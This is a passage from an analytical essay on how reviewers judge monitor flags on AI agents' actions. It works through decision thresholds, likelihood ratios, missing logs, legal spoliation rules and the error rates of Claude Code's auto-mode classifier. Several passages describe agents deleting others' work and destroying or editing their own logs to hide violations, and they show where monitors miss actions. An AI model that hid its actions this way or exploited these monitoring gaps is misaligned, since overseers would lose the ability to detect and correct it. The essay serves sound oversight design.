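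A company could therefore ask its reviewers to estimate *U* and *R* and work out the threshold from those, instead of asking how sure they would want to be. The calculation may still leave out things people reasonably care about. In the Rwandan study, adding cost and regret raised one calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Reviewers usually get evidence piece by piece, and odds are easier to update than probabilities. The odds of a violation are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of one in six means odds of 1 to 5. The reviewer should reverse the flag when the odds of a violation are below *U/R*.

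Each new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the action was a violation than if it was not. The reviewer multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 makes a violation more probable, and a ratio below 1 makes it less probable.

The branch case illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose the company lets an agent delete branches from the shared server if the user wants them deleted and owns them. The list of branches is missing. Among past flags on batch deletions that followed a vague request, one in six was correct, so the reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 5 that this flag is correct. Those odds already account for the vagueness of "clean up old branches", because the past requests were all vague too.

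The reviewer then finds an earlier message in which the user complained that the server was full of their own dead branches. Suppose such a message is six times as probable if the user had authorised the deletion as if they hadn't. Its likelihood ratio is then 1/6, and the odds that the deletion was unauthorised fall from 1:5 to 1:30, a probability of 3.2%. With *R* at 20 times *U*, the threshold is odds of 1:20, or 4.8%. The reviewer should reverse the flag, although the list of branches is still missing and could still show that the agent was wrong.

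Given only what they knew before reading the message, the reviewer should have upheld the flag, even though it had a five-in-six chance of being false. To justify a reversal, the message had to be more than four times as likely if the action was authorised as if it was not.

The answer is sensitive to the starting odds. If the case had come from the earlier example's queue, in which 24% of flags are correct, the same message would have left a probability of about 4.9%, and the reviewer should have upheld the flag. A company would have to check well over a hundred flags to tell a precision of 24% from one of 17%. A small error near the threshold does little harm, however, because at 4.9% the expected losses are 0.95*U* for upholding and 0.98*U* for reversing. An error in the estimate of *R* can matter more, because a reviewer may apply the same wrong figure to hundreds of cases.

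Some monitors attach a score that looks like a probability of violation, but it is accurate only for a mix of cases like the one the developers used to set it. A reviewer who wants to start from the score should first adjust it for the base rate of the traffic under review. Elkan proved how to do this conversion. The reviewer divides the score's odds by the old base-rate odds and multiplies by the new ones. For example, a score of 50% that was accurate on a test collection with 15% violations becomes about 10% on traffic with 1.9% violations. The conversion assumes that violations look the same in both places and that innocent actions do too, which is doubtful if researchers provoked the violations in the test collection.

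### What waiting is worth

The reviewer could also hold the case open and try to get the missing list. Suppose the code-hosting service has a record of who created each branch, which would settle the matter. If the reviewer reverses now, the expected loss is 1/31 of 20*U*, or about 0.65*U*. The record would let the reviewer avoid that loss, so waiting for it is worthwhile only if the delay causes a loss smaller than 0.65*U*. In the example where *U* is one working day, that is about five hours.

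During the delay, the agent may have to stop work until the case closes, and someone has to chase the hosting service. The last copies of the deleted work may also disappear. If the chance of that is one in ten for a day's wait, it adds about 0.06*U* to the expected harm from waiting, since losing the copies matters only if the flag was correct.

The value of settling a case depends on how probable a violation already is. With *R* at 20 times *U*:

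| Probability of violation | Expected cost of reversing now | Expected cost of upholding now | Better verdict now | Most that conclusive evidence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10*U* | 0.995*U* | Reverse | 0.10*U* |
| 3.2% | 0.65*U* | 0.97*U* | Reverse | 0.65*U* |
| 4.8% | 0.95*U* | 0.95*U* | Either | 0.95*U* |
| 16.7% | 3.3*U* | 0.83*U* | Uphold | 0.83*U* |
| 50% | 10*U* | 0.50*U* | Uphold | 0.50*U* |
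| 90% | 18*U* | 0.10*U* | Uphold | 0.10*U* |

Conclusive evidence helps the reviewer most at the threshold, where they have the least reason to prefer either verdict, and helps little when one verdict is already clearly better.

The mathematics of this third choice comes from research on machines that recognise written characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to correct readings, errors and "rejections," in which the machine does not name the character. Rejecting in this sense means holding a flag open, not reversing it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the optimum rule for when to reject, now called Chow's rule.

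*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple rule for cases with two possible answers and equally serious errors. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for holding a case, the rule is to answer only when the probability of one answer is below *c* or above 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, the reviewer answers below 20% or above 80% and holds everything in between. If *c* were above 0.5, holding a case would never make sense, because even a coin toss is right half the time.

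A reviewer whose two errors do different amounts of harm can use an asymmetric version. Let *D* be the harm from holding a case open until evidence settles it. Holding does less expected harm than reversing when *p* is above *D/R*, and less than upholding when *p* is below 1 − *D/U*. If *D* is 0.3*U* in the branch case, the reviewer should reverse below 1.5%, uphold above 70% and wait in between. At 3.2%, the reviewer should now wait for the hosting service, but should have reversed when there was nothing more to learn.

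*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole queue. An automated classifier decides the cases with very low or very high scores and sends those between two thresholds to people. If the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, the value of a human check is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Reviewers who can check only a fixed number of cases should therefore take those with *p* closest to 50%.

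The researchers simulated queues of 10,000 cases and found diminishing returns from extra checking. When the scores clustered near 0 and 1 and people checked 20% of the cases, the best thresholds gave an F1 score of about 0.93. (F1 combines precision with the share of real positives caught, and 1 is perfect.) On scores from their own record-matching system, they estimated an F1 above 0.985 with people checking under 3% of cases. But they had no verified answers for those records, so the estimate assumes the system's probabilities are correct. They also assume that human reviewers never make mistakes.

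The two authors leave unequal costs for others to add, but these costs affect which flags on agents people should review. A policy centred on 50% would send a case at 50% to a person before one at 5%. But when *R* is 20 times *U*, the table shows that settling the case at 50% is worth about 0.5*U*, while settling the one at 5% is worth nearly twice as much. The reviewer would almost certainly uphold the flag at 50% anyway, so settling that case would save only the cost of a possible false flag.

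All these rules need accurate probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimated from data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that in that case, a separate threshold for each answer gives a better balance of errors and rejections. A reviewer's 3.2% is also an estimate, and probably a rougher one. If a company finds that 6% of the cases its reviewers put at 3% are violations, it should adjust its thresholds. The estimates can still be useful if they rank the cases in roughly the right order.

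More evidence seldom settles a case completely. Suppose the hosting service won't help, so the reviewer asks the team whether anyone has lost work. The chance that somebody says yes is 80% if the deletion was a violation and 5%, by mistake, if it wasn't. A yes raises the probability of a violation from 3.2% to about 35%, and the reviewer should uphold the flag. Silence lowers it to 0.7%, and the reviewer should reverse the flag. Asking reduces the expected loss from 0.65*U* to 0.18*U*. This reduction of about 0.47*U* is roughly three-quarters of what conclusive evidence would achieve.

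A reviewer needn't ask a question if no answer could change the verdict. If the odds of a violation are 1 to 30 and the threshold for upholding the flag is 1 to 20, an answer has to raise the odds by half to justify upholding. If the most damaging possible answer is only 1.2 times as probable after a violation as it is otherwise, the reviewer should reverse the flag without asking.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to order a test. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which Boyles and colleagues gave doctors hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For a stable patient in hospital, the doctors' choices implied that they would treat once the probability of tuberculosis reached about 80%, and a common rapid test could change the decision if that probability was between 8% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the treatment threshold was 3.4%, and the test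 could change the decision only between 0.08% and 23%. Above 23%, the doctor should treat even if the test came back negative.

### A full log and a fragment

A 3% probability that a flag is correct can come from very different records. In one case, the complete log shows that the user created eleven of the twelve deleted branches, and the twelfth carries an old account name that is almost certainly the user's as well. In another case, only the deletion command survives, and the reviewer knows that 3% of past flags on similar commands were correct. Under a rule with a 4.8% threshold, the reviewer would reverse both flags. Yet many people would readily reverse the flag with the full log but hesitate with only the command.

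The fragment lacks what the economist Keynes called "weight," the amount of evidence a conclusion rests on. New evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, but it always adds weight. If the reviewer of the fragment recovered half the list of branches, the probability of a violation might fall to 1% or rise to 90%, but the weight would increase either way. As *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out, Keynes later insisted that "very uncertain" does not mean the same as "very improbable."

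The legal scholar Dale Nance has applied this idea to courts. *Weight of Evidence* defines weight as how fully people have developed the evidence, which is separate from how strongly it favours one side. *Keynesian Weight and Decision Making* (2016) starts from the problem of "naked statistical evidence," which describes a whole class of cases but nothing specific to the one in dispute. The 3% from the fragment is evidence of this kind.

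One could argue that a reviewer should never reverse a flag on so little evidence. A colleague whose work has vanished could fairly object that nobody looked at what the agent did to it, and that the reviewer dismissed the complaint because most complaints are unfounded. The 3% may also be wrong for this case, because it comes from all past flags on similar commands, and logs may go missing more often after violations than after innocent work. On this view, a reviewer needs some minimum record before reversing a flag, however low the probability of a violation.

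Thin evidence matters only if further inquiry could change the verdict. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes a similar point about medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to affect what the doctor does. If the rest of the log is gone for good, waiting won't add to the record. Refusing to reverse then means upholding the flag or leaving the agent under suspicion indefinitely. Among 100 such cases, with a 3% chance that each flag is correct, upholding every flag does 97*U* of harm and reversing every flag does 60*U*, so a ban on reversing would increase the total harm.

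The reply seems right to me as far as the costs go, but it doesn't answer the worry that the 3% is wrong.

If violations made up 6% of the cases with missing logs, reversing all 100 flags would result in a loss of 120*U*, compared with 94*U* for upholding them. A company can correct for this by tracing a sample of cases with similar gaps through other sources to estimate their violation rate. If it can't do this, the reviewer should allow for the gap when estimating the probability of a violation. A fixed minimum for how complete the record must be would be much cruder, since it would apply equally to gaps that matter and gaps that don't.

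The weight of evidence is most useful for deciding when to stop gathering more. *On Keynes's conception of the Weight of Evidence* treats it this way, and argues that people often decide whether to stop by judging how complete their information is. This requires some idea of how much relevant information they lack. Nance also resists treating weight as just another factor in an overall judgement of the evidence. For a reviewer, this suggests first asking whether any obtainable evidence is worth the delay, and applying the reversal threshold only if none is.

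The two cases at 3% may then get different verdicts. A reviewer with the full log has nothing left to look for and should reverse the flag. A reviewer with only the fragment should probably wait if the hosting service can supply the list by tomorrow, because the list is worth up to 0.6*U*. If nobody can supply it, the reviewer should reverse this flag too, unless there is reason to think the missing log makes a violation more probable.

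### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers usually see the monitor's reason for a flag alongside the log. In the branch case, the reason might be "The agent deleted shared branches that the user had not asked it to delete." The monitor may have read exactly the same log as the reviewer, so its reason may add no information, even though it reads like a witness's account.

Suppose the reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 5 that the flag is correct, based on the monitor's past flags, and then treats the monitor's written reason as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds rise to 4 to 5. The user's message about dead branches lowers them to 4 to 30, a probability of about 12%, and the reviewer upholds the flag. But the starting odds already included the monitor's suspicion, so the reviewer has counted it twice. Counting it once gives odds of 1 to 30, a probability of 3.2%, and the reviewer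 should reverse the flag.

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only when each one measures what a piece of evidence adds to the evidence already counted. Elkan describes double counting in naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features of a case as independent once the right answer is fixed. Its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 because it counts overlapping features as separate evidence. A reviewer faces a similar problem with two monitors that read the same log, especially if both use the same underlying model and tend to make the same mistakes.

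The reason given for a flag can still help by directing the reviewer to a line in the log that they would have missed, which they can then judge directly. Flags with some kinds of reason may also be correct more often. If flags that name a specific command are correct one time in three, and vaguer flags one time in ten, the reviewer should start from the rate for the kind of flag they are reviewing instead of the original odds of 1 to 5.

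A monitor's reason for a flag can also be new evidence if the monitor read something that the reviewer can't. For example, a reason from OpenAI's internal monitor might include a colleague's name from a list that has since disappeared. But the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives no tool outputs. If its reason included a claim that the branches belonged to a colleague, and neither the user's messages nor the commands supported this, the claim would be a guess.

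A flag can be correct even when the reason given for it is wrong, as the smaller judge's correct flags in Kezendirane's experiment show. A reviewer who finds that the reason is false has one less argument for upholding the flag, but should still check the rest of the evidence before deciding.

### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

Reversing a correct flag is the worse mistake in the branch case, but in a famous case from 1983, confirming a false warning would have been worse. Just after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. A siren sounded and a screen indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Four more warnings followed within minutes. Petrov had to decide whether to confirm the attack, which would be like upholding a flag, or report a false alarm, which would be like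 reversing it.

Petrov had only part of the evidence. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that the signal had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. He found it suspicious that it had passed them all so clearly. A separate group of operators told him they had registered no missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed a launch either, but it could detect missiles only well after takeoff, so the lack of early confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm.

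The number of missiles was better evidence. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Petrov expected the United States to start a war only with a massive attack, and decided that nobody would start one with five missiles. A report of just five was therefore much more likely if the system had failed than if a war had begun.

Forden and colleagues explain that all five warnings came from one satellite, Cosmos 1382. They think that sunlight reflecting off high clouds above an American missile base fooled its sensors, and that the count rose as different clouds caught the light. Once one cloud had triggered a false warning, more were likely, so the later warnings added very little evidence of an attack. He could have made the mistake of treating the five as independent. If each warning was three times as probable in a real attack as without one, that would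 have multiplied the odds of an attack by 243.

Petrov reported a malfunction, and no missiles arrived. In an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he put his confidence at "only 50/50." He gave that figure more than 30 years later, so it may not be exactly what he thought that night.

If he was right about the odds, the probability of an attack was ten times the threshold in the branch case. The rule still supports reversing the alarm if wrongly confirming it would have done more harm than wrongly dismissing it. A mistaken confirmation could have helped to start a nuclear war. A mistaken dismissal would have lost the Soviet leaders around 15 minutes of warning, since Forden and colleagues put satellite warning at perhaps 30 minutes and radar warning at up to 15. *R* should exclude the destruction from a real attack,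 except for any part that those extra minutes could have prevented, because the missiles would have landed whatever Petrov reported. If *U* was 20 times *R*, he should have dismissed the alarm at any probability of attack below about 95%.

The size of *U* is disputed. The BBC describes a retaliatory strike as almost certain in the political climate of the time. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for confirmation from radar. If so, a mistaken confirmation was much less likely to start a war. Dismissing a real warning would also have done less harm, because the leaders would not have launched on the satellite warning alone. Since both harms shrink, the threshold may stay much the same.

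Petrov does not seem to have weighed how much harm each possible mistake would do. He told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about whether he would start a third world war, and that he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. At 50/50, reliability alone could not have settled the matter. The rule supports his decision but doesn't describe how he reached it, and the fact that the alarm was false is not by itself evidence that the rule is good.

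His decision was also easier to correct than a confirmation would have been. Radar would have revealed a real attack within about a quarter of an hour, whereas nobody could have called back a retaliatory strike. A company can also make reversals easier to correct. If it kept copies of every deleted branch for a month, a colleague who lost work after a wrongful reversal could ask for it back. If this cut *R* from 20 times *U* to twice *U*, the reversal threshold would rise from 4.8% to 33%, and the reviewer could have reversed the branch-deletion flag at the original odds of 1 to 5, before finding the user's message.

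## What a gap in the record shows and who should bear its cost

The reviewer in the branch case reversed the flag at odds of 1 to 30 without seeing the list of remote branches. In doing so, the reviewer assumed that the list was missing for reasons unrelated to what the agent did. If such lists disappear more often after an agent has deleted someone else's work, the missing list is itself evidence of a violation.

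A company also has to decide who bears the consequences of a gap, for example the team that failed to keep the log or the user whose agent is under suspicion. This is separate from deciding what the gap is evidence of, because a team that lost a log may deserve to bear the consequences even if the log would have shown nothing wrong.

### When a reviewer can ignore a gap

Statisticians have the same problem with surveys. If a printing fault removes the income question from some forms, they can still estimate average income from the other forms. But if rich people tend to leave the question blank, that estimate will be too low.

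Rubin sorted missing data by cause, as van Buuren explains in *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same probability of being missing. They are missing at random if that probability depends only on information the analyst has, and missing not at random if it depends on the missing values themselves.

Any of these could happen in the branch case. A faulty disk might lose one list in 100, whatever the list contains. The logging software might cut off long sessions, so that the loss depends on session length, which the reviewer can still see. Or the agent might erase lists that contain colleagues' names, so that the loss depends on exactly what the reviewer wants to know. This last kind of gap is an example of informative missingness, because it is more likely if one answer is true than if the other is.

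A reviewer who multiplies odds by likelihood ratios is making a Bayesian inference. Rubin showed in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) that such an inference can ignore the cause of a gap if the data are missing at random and whatever governs the losses is "distinct" from what the analyst is estimating. "Distinct" roughly means that learning how often data go missing would reveal nothing about the answer. This second condition could fail if teams that are careless with logs are also careless with permissions. A team with many lost logs would then deserve higher starting odds of a violation, even if each loss was an accident.

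### The likelihood ratio of a gap

A gap has a likelihood ratio like any other piece of evidence: its probability after a violation divided by its probability after innocent work.

If the list is equally likely to go missing whether or not there was a violation, the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1 to 30, and the reviewer should reverse the flag. If the list is three times as likely to go missing after a violation as without one, the odds rise to 1 to 10, a probability of 9.1%. This is above the 4.8% threshold, so the flag stands.

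Any ratio above 1.5 would change the verdict here, because the case was already close to the threshold. If the probability of a violation had been 0.5%, the ratio would have needed to be about 10.

As with a monitor's stated reason, a reviewer can count a gap twice. Suppose half of all sessions are long. Long sessions lose their lists 10% of the time and contain violations 10% of the time, while both figures are 1% for short sessions. Suppose also that among sessions of the same length, lists are equally likely to be missing with or without a violation. Across all sessions, lists are still about 1.7 times as likely to be missing when there was a violation as when there wasn't, because long sessions have more of both. If the reviewer's starting odds already come from sessions of the same length, the gap shouldn't change them.

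The ratio also depends on how often logs disappear by accident. Suppose agents hide 2% of their violations by destroying the list and never destroy it after innocent work. Starting from odds of 1 to 30, the missing list then has these effects:

| Lists lost by accident | Likelihood ratio of the gap | Probability of violation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21 | 41% | Uphold |
| 1% | 3 | 9% | Uphold |
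| 5% | 1.4 | 4.4% | Reverse |
| 10% | 1.2 | 3.8% | Reverse |

The agents behave identically in every row. A missing list is much more suspicious where logs are reliable, because an accident is a less likely explanation. A company that improves its logging will have fewer gaps, and its reviewers will learn more from each gap that remains.

### Estimating the ratio

The company can use routine sessions to estimate the denominator of the ratio, which is the probability of a gap without a violation. Nearly all of these sessions involve no violation, so the share that lost the output of a listing command is close to that probability. The company should count only sessions with the same tools and logging system as the flagged one and a similar length.

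The top half of the ratio is much harder to estimate because confirmed violations are rare. Suppose 2% of routine sessions lose the list and the company has 50 confirmed violations. It would expect one missing list among them if the ratio were 1, and three if the ratio were 3. But there is about a 19% chance of finding no more than one if the true ratio is 3, and about an 8% chance of finding three or more if it is 1, so 50 violations are too few to tell the two ratios apart reliably.

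The confirmed violations may also be a misleading sample. Investigators usually confirm a violation by reading the log, so the log survived in most confirmed cases. Counting gaps among those cases would understate the ratio. The company should use violations discovered in other ways, such as through a colleague's complaint or the hosting service's records.

The company can also get the ratio more directly by tracing a sample of cases through such sources, as it might do to check its violation rate. If 9% of the traced cases with missing lists are violations, compared with 3% of similar cases with intact lists, the ratio is about 3.

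A reviewer with no data can still work out how much hiding it would take to change the verdict. The verdict in the branch case changes only if the ratio exceeds 1.5. If accidents destroy 1% of lists, agents would have to hide about one violation in 200 to produce that ratio. The reviewer may be able to judge whether this is plausible without knowing the exact figure.

### Four gaps with different causes

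Suppose a logging service failed for an hour and lost the output of 400 sessions, including the one in which the branch was deleted. One agent's conduct is unlikely to have caused this, so the ratio is close to 1 and the reviewer should reverse the flag. But the timing is worth checking, because if the failure began seconds after the deletion and affected only that agent's machine, the agent may have caused it, deliberately or not.

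A privacy rule usually hides information based on its type, whether or not the agent did anything wrong. If the rule hides every list that contains names, a hidden list of branches has a ratio of about 1. But if it hides only the names of people other than the user, a blacked-out name shows that the list included a colleague's branch. This makes a violation more likely, although the agent may not have deleted that branch.

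A company can often fill a gap left by a privacy rule without breaking the rule. According to K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026), a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to produce millions of chat logs on condition that it anonymised references to users. The reviewer in the branch case needs even less information. Someone with access could replace each name with "requester" or "somebody else", which would show whether the agent had deleted other people's work.

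If an agent can write to its own log, a gap in that log might be strong evidence or almost worthless, as the table shows. The 2% concealment rate is invented, so a company would need to replace it with a rate from its own tests. If another system recorded the agent deleting the log, the reviewer has evidence of a specific action. That action may itself be a violation, though an agent told to free disk space might delete a log innocently. An intact log also deserves less trust if the agent could have edited it, as agents did in some of METR's transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

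In the last case, the operator (the company that runs the agent) has the logs but doesn't hand them over. The gap is informative if the operator tends to withhold the logs that look bad. If it withholds nearly all of its logs, the gap reveals very little about any one case.

Appeals Centre Europe, a social media dispute body based in Dublin, reviews platforms' decisions to remove posts, leave them up or suspend accounts. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that the Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in a year and received two. Suppose half of 850 decisions were wrong, and Google supplied content only for the two it was surest of winning. Google would still be only about 1.005 times as likely to withhold content for a wrong decision as for a right one. A reviewer could reasonably object to Google's conduct, but should learn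 almost nothing from it about whether a particular decision was right.

### Lost evidence in US courts

A reviewer could accept that an operator's silence proves nothing and still rule against the operator. The ruling would decide who bears the consequences of the gap without changing the probability that a violation occurred. This differs from what lawyers call an "adverse inference", which is the conclusion that lost evidence was probably bad for whoever lost it.

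Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, rewritten in 2015, covers lost electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have kept the evidence for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice." The court must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before it may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case against that party.

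EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the drafting committee's reasons. The committee argued that deliberate destruction suggests the evidence would have hurt the party responsible, but that even gross negligence does not, because a careless party might just as easily lose evidence that would have helped it. On this view, negligent loss has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The committee also excused losses that happen despite reasonable care, such as those from a flood or a failed cloud service.

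The Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) shows how demanding the intent requirement is. Richard Hoffer sued police officers for using excessive force, and a video of the first use of a Taser on him was missing. The officer who fired it testified that the video "had somehow been overwritten." Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she saw another officer holding a USB drive and heard that officer say, "It shows everything that we did and nothing that he did." The trial judge refused to tell the jury that it could presume the video was unfavourable to the police. He saw no clear evidence that the video had ever existed, and noted that the officers had not hidden that the Taser was used twice. The appeals court agreed and held that intent must be shown to be more likely than not, and that negligence is not enough.

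A reviewer who followed the court's standard would ignore some useful evidence. In the table's row for 1% accidental losses, the missing list leaves a 9% chance of a violation but only about a 6% chance that the agent destroyed the list to hide one, so a court would be far from finding intent. The reviewer should still uphold the flag, because 9% is above the threshold. Courts have good reason to require proof of intent before they impose a severe sanction, but a reviewer who is estimating a probability doesn't need it.

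Courts have milder options when they can't find intent. They may let the jury hear about the loss and weigh it with the other evidence, which is closer to what a reviewer does. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a legal review of early decisions under the new rule, describes others. In one case, the court barred a party from offering testimony about what people had seen on a missing section of videotape. In another, the court planned to tell jurors not to count a video's absence against the party who had asked for it. A reviewer could likewise refuse to accept an operator's word that a list the operator lost had contained only the user's branches.

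Other courts allow an adverse inference for carelessness. Casemine describes a New York case in which the defendants negligently failed to keep surveillance footage. The appeals court allowed an adverse inference, but decided that barring the defendants' own evidence about the video would damage their defence too much. In *Hoffer*, the Second Circuit also kept its negligence standard for evidence that isn't electronic. Carelessly losing a paper document is no more incriminating than carelessly losing a computer file, so these rules make more sense as a way to make the careless party bear the risk that the lost evidence would have helped the other side.

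### Default decisions against online platforms

European dispute bodies decide much more openly who should bear the consequences of missing evidence. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take disputes with online platforms to certified independent bodies, whose decisions are not binding. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (May 2026), the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour if a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days. If the dispute concerns a post that the platform left up, the Centre may instead view the post through the user's link.

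Most of the Centre's decisions are defaults, in which it receives no content and decides for the user. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* gives the latest figures, for October 2025 to September 2026. The Centre decided more than 16,800 disputes, 10,000 of them (about 60%) by default. It reviewed the content in nearly 5,000 and disagreed with the platform in 74% of those. It decided another 1,950 for the platform on procedural grounds, because the platform's response showed that the case fell outside the law's scope. Defaults had made up 72% of decisions in the year to March 2026, which overlaps with the later period by six months.

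A default decision does not mean that the platform was probably wrong. In the year to March, Appeals Centre Europe received content for fewer than 150 account suspensions and overturned 35% of those it reviewed. If the thousands of suspensions it couldn't review were similar, about two-thirds of the defaults favoured users whose suspensions were justified. The true share would be lower if platforms supplied the cases they expected to win, as they may have done. But the Centre's rule doesn't depend on knowing that share.

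Mixing defaults with reviewed cases can therefore misrepresent how often platforms are wrong. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, but in 72.1% of those with a full legal review. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that missing information decided 66% of User Rights' cases about restricted content in which it expected the platform to supply that content. Nearly all of those decisions favoured the person complaining. A company that counted every flag reversed for lack of evidence as false would likewise underestimate its monitor's precision.

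### Should whoever controls the record lose?

The argument for default decisions is that the party that keeps the record can prevent a gap far more easily than anyone else, and will take more care if a gap means losing. If reviewers instead reverse flags whenever a gap looks accidental, an operator that wants fewer flags upheld has a reason to let its logs fail. The gap's likelihood ratio may then rise, because operators will be most tempted to lose the logs of violations. A ratio measured before operators learned how reviewers treat gaps could soon be out of date.

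The European system offers only weak evidence about the incentive, because losing costs platforms so little. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, note that platforms pay the dispute body's costs whether they win or lose. Their article draws on a working group of platforms, so it isn't neutral, but the point about fees is important. They describe a laboratory experiment in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec modeled content moderation as a game and found that outside dispute settlement made providers' decisions more accurate. Unlike in the EU's system, decisions in the experiment were binding and fees depended on the outcome. The person complaining paid a fee, and the platform refunded it and paid the dispute body only if the complaint succeeded.

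Platforms can also ignore a default decision. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of its User Rights cases, while Meta's platforms did so in around 13% of theirs. A user who wins by default against Meta may therefore remain suspended without a proper review. The poor supply of records shows that weak penalties haven't been enough, but it doesn't show that stronger ones would fail.

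Control is also less clear than the argument assumes. A YouTube spokesperson said in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share users' data, according to Black Belt News Network. The two have since finalised a data-sharing agreement. MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025) describes a paper in which an industry group complained that the rules on sharing information were unpredictable. The dispute bodies reply that the law already permits the sharing they need. In the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), they say that a platform's failure to cooperate may count against it and that a refusal must give reasons specific to the dispute. Without that requirement, a platform that would lose by staying silent could send a standard excuse instead.

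Several companies may each hold part of an agent's record, which makes it even harder to tell who controls it. Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026) suggests that a US court may treat logs on an AI vendor's servers as under the customer's control if the customer has a right to retrieve them. But courts have not yet settled which steps to preserve AI records count as reasonable. In the branch case, the user may have no control over any of the logs.

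The effect of ruling against the party that controls the record also depends on which party that is. A social media platform makes the disputed decision and holds the content, so ruling against it means overturning its decision. If an outside monitor flags an agent and the agent's operator loses the log, ruling against the operator means upholding the flag. If one company runs the agent, the monitor and the log, as Anthropic and OpenAI do internally, the principle can't settle the case because the same company is on both sides.

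A serious objection to any automatic penalty is that it would punish innocent failures, since no company can prevent every loss. EDRM reports the rule-making committee's concern that the threat of severe sanctions had led parties to spend too much on preserving data. A company that would lose every case with a gap might log far more than its reviewers need, including private information it would be better not to keep. Excusing losses that happen despite reasonable care would reduce this pressure, but someone would then have to investigate how each gap arose.

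The penalty can also fall on the wrong person. About 1,100 of the Centre's defaults in the year to March concerned posts that somebody had reported and the platform had left up. In these cases the Centre decided for the person who complained, and so against the post's author, without seeing the post. If the platform followed such a decision, the author could lose a legitimate post because the platform had failed to supply it. Similarly, if a reviewer upholds a flag because a logging team lost the list, the user could lose their agent's permissions while the team faces no penalty.

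A company can avoid much of this by penalizing the gap in the record separately from the verdict on the AI's action. US courts do something similar with legal costs. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) describes a case in which an insurer intentionally failed to preserve emails and other records. The court ordered an adverse inference instruction and made the insurer pay the costs of raising the issue, but let it keep its defences.

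In the branch case, if the list disappeared through carelessness and its absence isn't evidence either way, the reviewer should still reverse the flag. The company can then charge the logging team for the time spent looking for the list, and for any colleague's work that turns out to be lost because the reviewer couldn't see it. That gives the team a reason to keep better logs without treating an action that was probably innocent as a violation.

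## How the reversal threshold changes the error rates

When a company changes its reversal threshold, it changes the verdicts on many flags at once. If reviewers reverse flags more readily, they correct more false flags but also clear more actions that were violations. The numbers depend on the monitor, how much of the record survives, and what share of the flags were correct.

### Errors after two stages

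Suppose a monitor catches a share *r* of violations and also flags a share *f* of innocent actions. Reviewers then read every flag. They wrongly reverse a share *w* of the correct flags and clear a share *c* of the false ones. The error rates for the whole system are

violations missed = 1 − *r*(1 − *w*)

innocent actions still flagged = *f*(1 − *c*)

The system catches a violation only if the monitor flags it and the reviewer lets the flag stand, so the first formula multiplies the share of violations flagged by the share of those flags that stand. For example, a monitor might flag 80% of violations and 5% of innocent actions. If reviewers reverse one correct flag in ten and nine false flags in ten, the system misses 28% of violations and leaves flags on 0.5% of innocent actions. Perfect reviewers would remove every false flag, but the system would still miss 20% of violations because reviewers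 see only the actions that the monitor flagged.

It often makes sense to set the monitor to flag too many actions, because reviewers can reverse a false flag but never hear about the actions the monitor misses.

### Auto mode's second look

In the two-stage design Anthropic built for Claude Code's auto mode, a model rather than a person rechecks whatever the fast filter blocks. The second stage receives the same input as the filter except for the final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning instead of an immediate yes or no. It therefore has no extra evidence, but like a human reviewer, it either lets the flag stand or reverses it.

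Anthropic's published error rates show how often it reverses each kind of flag:

| | Fast filter alone | With the second pass | Flags the second pass reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | About 95% of false flags |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | About 11% of correct flags |
| Invented data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | About 4% of correct flags |

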